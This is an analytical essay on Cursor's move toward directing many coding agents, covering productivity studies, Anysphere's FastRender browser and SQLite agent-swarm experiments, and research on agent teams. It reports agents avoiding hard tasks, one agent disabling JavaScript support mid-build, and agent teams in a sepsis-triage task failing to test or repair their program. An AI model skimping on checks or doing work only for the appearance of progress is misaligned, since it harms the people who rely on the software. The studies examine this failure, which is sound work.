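By 2026 Truell was describing something close to the Slack conversation he had rejected in 2024. He said in Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers* that programming used to be hard because computers "couldn't fill in the gaps", but that it was starting to feel like working with a human colleague. Cursor users could have that conversation through Slack or by voice. Clicking on part of a web page to show an agent what to change is the kind of precise gesture Truell had asked for, but it identifies part of the program's appearance, not its logic.

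Truell had also changed his mind about how closely to supervise AI. In May 2025 he said that the most successful customers divided their work into small pieces and reviewed each one before going on. Eleven months later, in *Meet the new Cursor*, he and Asif listed engineers "micromanaging individual agents" as a problem still to solve. They also promised to keep investing in the editor "until codebases are self-driving", although in 2025 Truell had distinguished Cursor from companies that wanted AI to do everything from start to finish.

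The company's main explanation is that the models improved. Truell told Anthropic that over the previous 12 months, models had become able to do longer and longer tasks, which had been very consequential for Cursor. Jonas added that the next big gains would come more from running additional agents in parallel than from helping one person work faster with one model. Nobody can make every small decision for dozens of agents, so this plan requires people to give up some of the control that Truell had defended.

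On Lenny's Podcast, Truell already expected people to start agents from Slack, let them work alone for a while, then take the work back and quickly edit it themselves. In August 2025 he spoke of delegating to many helpers in parallel. Since at least May 2025, his broad aim has been for people to say what they want and machines to write the code.

But control was part of the original goal as well as a precaution against weak models. Truell said in 2025 that the founders also had personal reasons for wanting to give people control, and better models don't remove those reasons. The 2026 interface lets users "dig deeper" when they want, which mostly means opening the files and reading the code. The readable representation would have let users keep control without reading code. The goal has shifted on this point, unless conversation with agents is a temporary stage. It may be, since Truell and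 Asif wrote that the interface for building software would change again as models improved.

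## Does directing agents produce more and better software?

Programmers who use agents produce much more code but only somewhat more finished software, and the evidence on quality is mixed. Most of the evidence comes from people working with one agent at a time, so it is a poor guide to supervising many.

### Cursor's own figures

In his February 2026 essay, Truell reported that Cursor had twice as many agent users as autocomplete users, according to the summary on daily.dev. He also wrote that cloud agents had made 35% of the company's own merged pull requests. 0dev's *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated* gives a later figure of 56%, up from 10% in December. People use the agents, though Anysphere encouraged this by putting them at the centre of the program. A rising share doesn't show that the company built more, because the agents may have made changes that engineers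 would otherwise have typed themselves.

Anysphere made a stronger claim in September 2026, when it released Projects, which has a coordinator direct other agents. Robbins and Lindh wrote that new users merged 30% more pull requests and that people who mainly used Projects merged six times as many. They were apparently describing Cursor's own staff, and they did not say what period they measured or whom they compared.

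A merged pull request is at least a change that someone accepted, but it may correct one word or add a whole payment system. A bug fix counts as much as the feature that caused the bug, and engineers can submit the same work as one pull request or as fifty. Robbins and Lindh mention migrations, in which agents replace one framework or styling system with another across a few hundred pull requests. Whatever tool they used, an engineer assigned to a migration would merge far more pull requests than their colleagues, and they would also have a good reason to choose Projects. The sixfold difference therefore partly reflects who chose Projects and for what work. The same may be true of the 30%, if people first try Projects when they have a lot to merge.

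### Two studies of Cursor's agent

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago reduced this problem by comparing whole companies. Cursor made its agent the default mode in early 2025, so the change reached all its customers, not just the keenest programmers. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Sarkar compared 24 companies that used Cursor with eight similar ones that did not, and found that those with the agent merged 39% more pull requests. Because the comparison group had only eight companies, a few unusual months at one of them could noticeably change the result.

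Sarkar found no significant rise in how often programmers reversed a change soon after merging it, and the share of bug fixes fell. These measures would reveal code that breaks quickly, but not code that is hard to change a year later. According to Plushcap, he also found that programmers accepted 6% more of the agent's code for each additional standard deviation of experience. Experienced programmers may be better at planning the work and judging the result.

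*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined the code itself. The study matched 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It then compared how the two groups changed over time, assuming that both would have developed alike without Cursor.

In the first month, the projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as He and colleagues would have expected without it. The gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by 29%, while the number of commits did not change significantly. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

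Much of the damage came from having more code. After He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but the code was still 9% more complex. They estimated that complexity slows later work, though it would have to triple to cancel Cursor's benefit. They suspect that many programmers also tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in speed continued in months when people were still editing their Cursor configuration.

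The companies and the open-source projects probably differ in how much they review code. Half of the projects using Cursor had three or fewer contributors, and a company that requires a second person to approve every change may catch more of the problems. Both studies also cover older models and mostly one agent at a time.

### Measuring the time saved

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed their tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Most participants used Cursor with Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7, and many had never used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that participants had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The models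 are long out of date, but the mistaken estimates are still a reason to distrust people's own reports of how much time agents save.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten people who had been in the first trial, and by 4% for the newcomers. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

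The true saving was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that benefited most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Participants who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording their time, because it is hard to divide the minutes between tasks when someone works on one while an agent does another. METR considered these measurements unreliable, so the trial provides little evidence about the way of working that Cursor 2.0 promoted.

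### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study, includes agents that work alone. It followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. The tools it tracked included GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which work in similar ways to Cursor, but not Cursor itself. The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been about as active a year earlier.

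Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases rose by 30%. Releases are the finished versions that users can install. The 30% covers only autocomplete and the agents that work alongside people. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish software themselves.

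Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, the output of each stage depends on the material that arrives from the stage before, X, and on human effort, H. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight, the formula for output is

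Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose the amount of code (X) and the reviewers' work (H) both start at 1, so that output (Y) is also 1. Tripling the code without more review raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The data do not cover software that companies write for themselves.

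None of these researchers timed how long people take to review the work of several agents, but many Cursor users run more than one at a time. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most active users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles of activity. The median pull request more than doubled in size during 2026, so each review probably takes longer. Users also often reject agents' work. In June 2026, they merged 67% of pull requests from single-turn conversations with a cloud agent and 59% of those from the longest conversations.

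Videos may sometimes reduce the work of reviewing. Jonas of Cursor told Latent Space that reviewing four models' attempts used to mean reading perhaps 700 changed lines from each, which he called horrible. He would rather watch four 20-second videos and continue with the most promising attempt. He said a video is a starting point and cannot replace reading the code.

### A web browser built by 2,000 agents

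Anysphere has tested far larger groups of agents than any of these programmers supervised. In January 2026 it published FastRender, a web browser that its agents had written in about a week. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the team first gave all the agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file. Each agent locked the file while using it, and some left it locked, so 20 agents progressed at the speed of two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

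The team then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out, working only on their assigned tasks. After each round, another agent judged whether to continue. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, Lin told Willison (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026). Nobody could steer the agents once they had started, and they wrote more than a million lines of code.

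Truell announced that the browser "kind of works" in a post that received more than six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). When Lin demonstrated it to Willison, it loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because an agent had turned off JavaScript support while other agents were still building it.

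Critics found that the published code did not build properly and that the agents had borrowed important components, although Anysphere had described the browser as built from scratch. One borrowed component arranged the elements on a page, which is a large part of a browser's job. Lin told Willison that his instructions had not specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. On the forum Hacker News, he replied that he had fixed the build errors and begun removing borrowed components. He rejected the claim that the agents had only connected existing parts.

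Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, agreed with Lin on that last point but thought the agents' own work was bad. R&D World quotes him calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti". In the Hacker News discussion, he objected that the loop that redraws the page did not follow web standards. He could not find his way around the code, although he could in Ladybird, another browser he had never worked on. He thought agents could help build a browser if experts set the patterns and stayed involved at every level.

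A programmer known as embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity that they built a browser in three days with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in FastRender, and displayed web pages without using any third-party Rust libraries. The comparison is not exact because FastRender was meant to do more, but much of FastRender's code was evidently unnecessary for displaying a page.

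Lin said he built FastRender to study how agents cooperate and never intended it for real use. He chose a browser partly because the web standards specify in detail what it should do, and the agents had copies of those standards. Even with this detailed specification, the agents did not produce a sound design.

### Rebuilding SQLite

Six months later, Lin wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software". To test an improved system, his team had agents write a new version of the database program SQLite in the language Rust, using only SQLite's manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. The team checked the results against millions of database queries with known answers, and did not tell the agents that this test existed.

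The old and new systems used the same models and had the same amount of time. After four hours, versions from the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests, while those from the old system passed 11% to 77%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Every configuration of the new system later reached 100%.

Better coordination accounted for the difference. Under the old system, planners that had no information about each other sometimes designed the same part in incompatible ways. Under the new one, planners recorded decisions in shared documents. Code based on a decision linked to the document, and the compiler checked the link. When two changes conflicted, an agent that had written neither resolved the conflict. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts in two hours, while the new one stayed below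 1,000. The new system's code was also shorter. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, the old system produced 19,013 lines that passed 97% of the tests, while the new one produced 4,645 lines that passed all of them.

The team also varied which models planned and which wrote the code. The results were of similar quality, but the costs differed by a factor of 15:

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
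|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Workers process most of the text, so a cheap worker model saves the most money. In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411 in total, and the planner accounted for the rest of the bill. The choice of planner also affected how much text the workers used. Fable 5 used less text for planning than Opus 4.8 did, but its workers needed far more to finish the job. Cursor sells Composer, so it benefits from the conclusion that cheap workers save the most money, but the size of the savings makes that conclusion plausible.

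The experiment used many agents even when one model did all the work. It therefore shows that one way of organising a large group is better than another, but not that a group is better than a single agent.

SQLite was also a favourable case for stating intent and leaving the code to machines. The manual settled most of the decisions, and the team had known answers to test against, so it could check the result without reading the code or relying on the agents' interpretation of the manual. A new product usually has no such answers, and its customers may change their minds once they see it. SQLite's public source code was probably also in the models' training data, so withholding it did not limit them to what was in the manual.

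The program passed every test, but it was not a replacement for SQLite. Cursor published the code from one run, in which Opus 4.8 did all the work. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out that this version lacks the interface that C programs use to connect to SQLite. It also has no locks to stop two programs from changing the same database file at once. The tests checked whether queries returned the right rows, but not whether the data would survive a crash.

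### Why teams of agents check less

Dividing work among agents can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average would be $1,445. The agents were given both goals and had to choose which one to miss.

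Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and five points or less with two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, though. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

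The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts to find out why. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or repair it when they did notice. Agents tended to stay within their assigned parts. These differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage there, but much less in the news task. Lin's team had seen something similar in its first browser experiment, where no agent took responsibility for the hard problems.

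Having the agents review each other's work or use a group chat did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the remedy only on Claude models and on goals designed to conflict, so it may not work as well for ordinary bugs.

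In best-of-N, each agent does the whole task alone, so it cannot leave the checking to another agent. Projects are more like the teams in the experiment, because the agents divide the work. A user could ask the coordinator to make one agent responsible for testing the finished program and let it repair any part.
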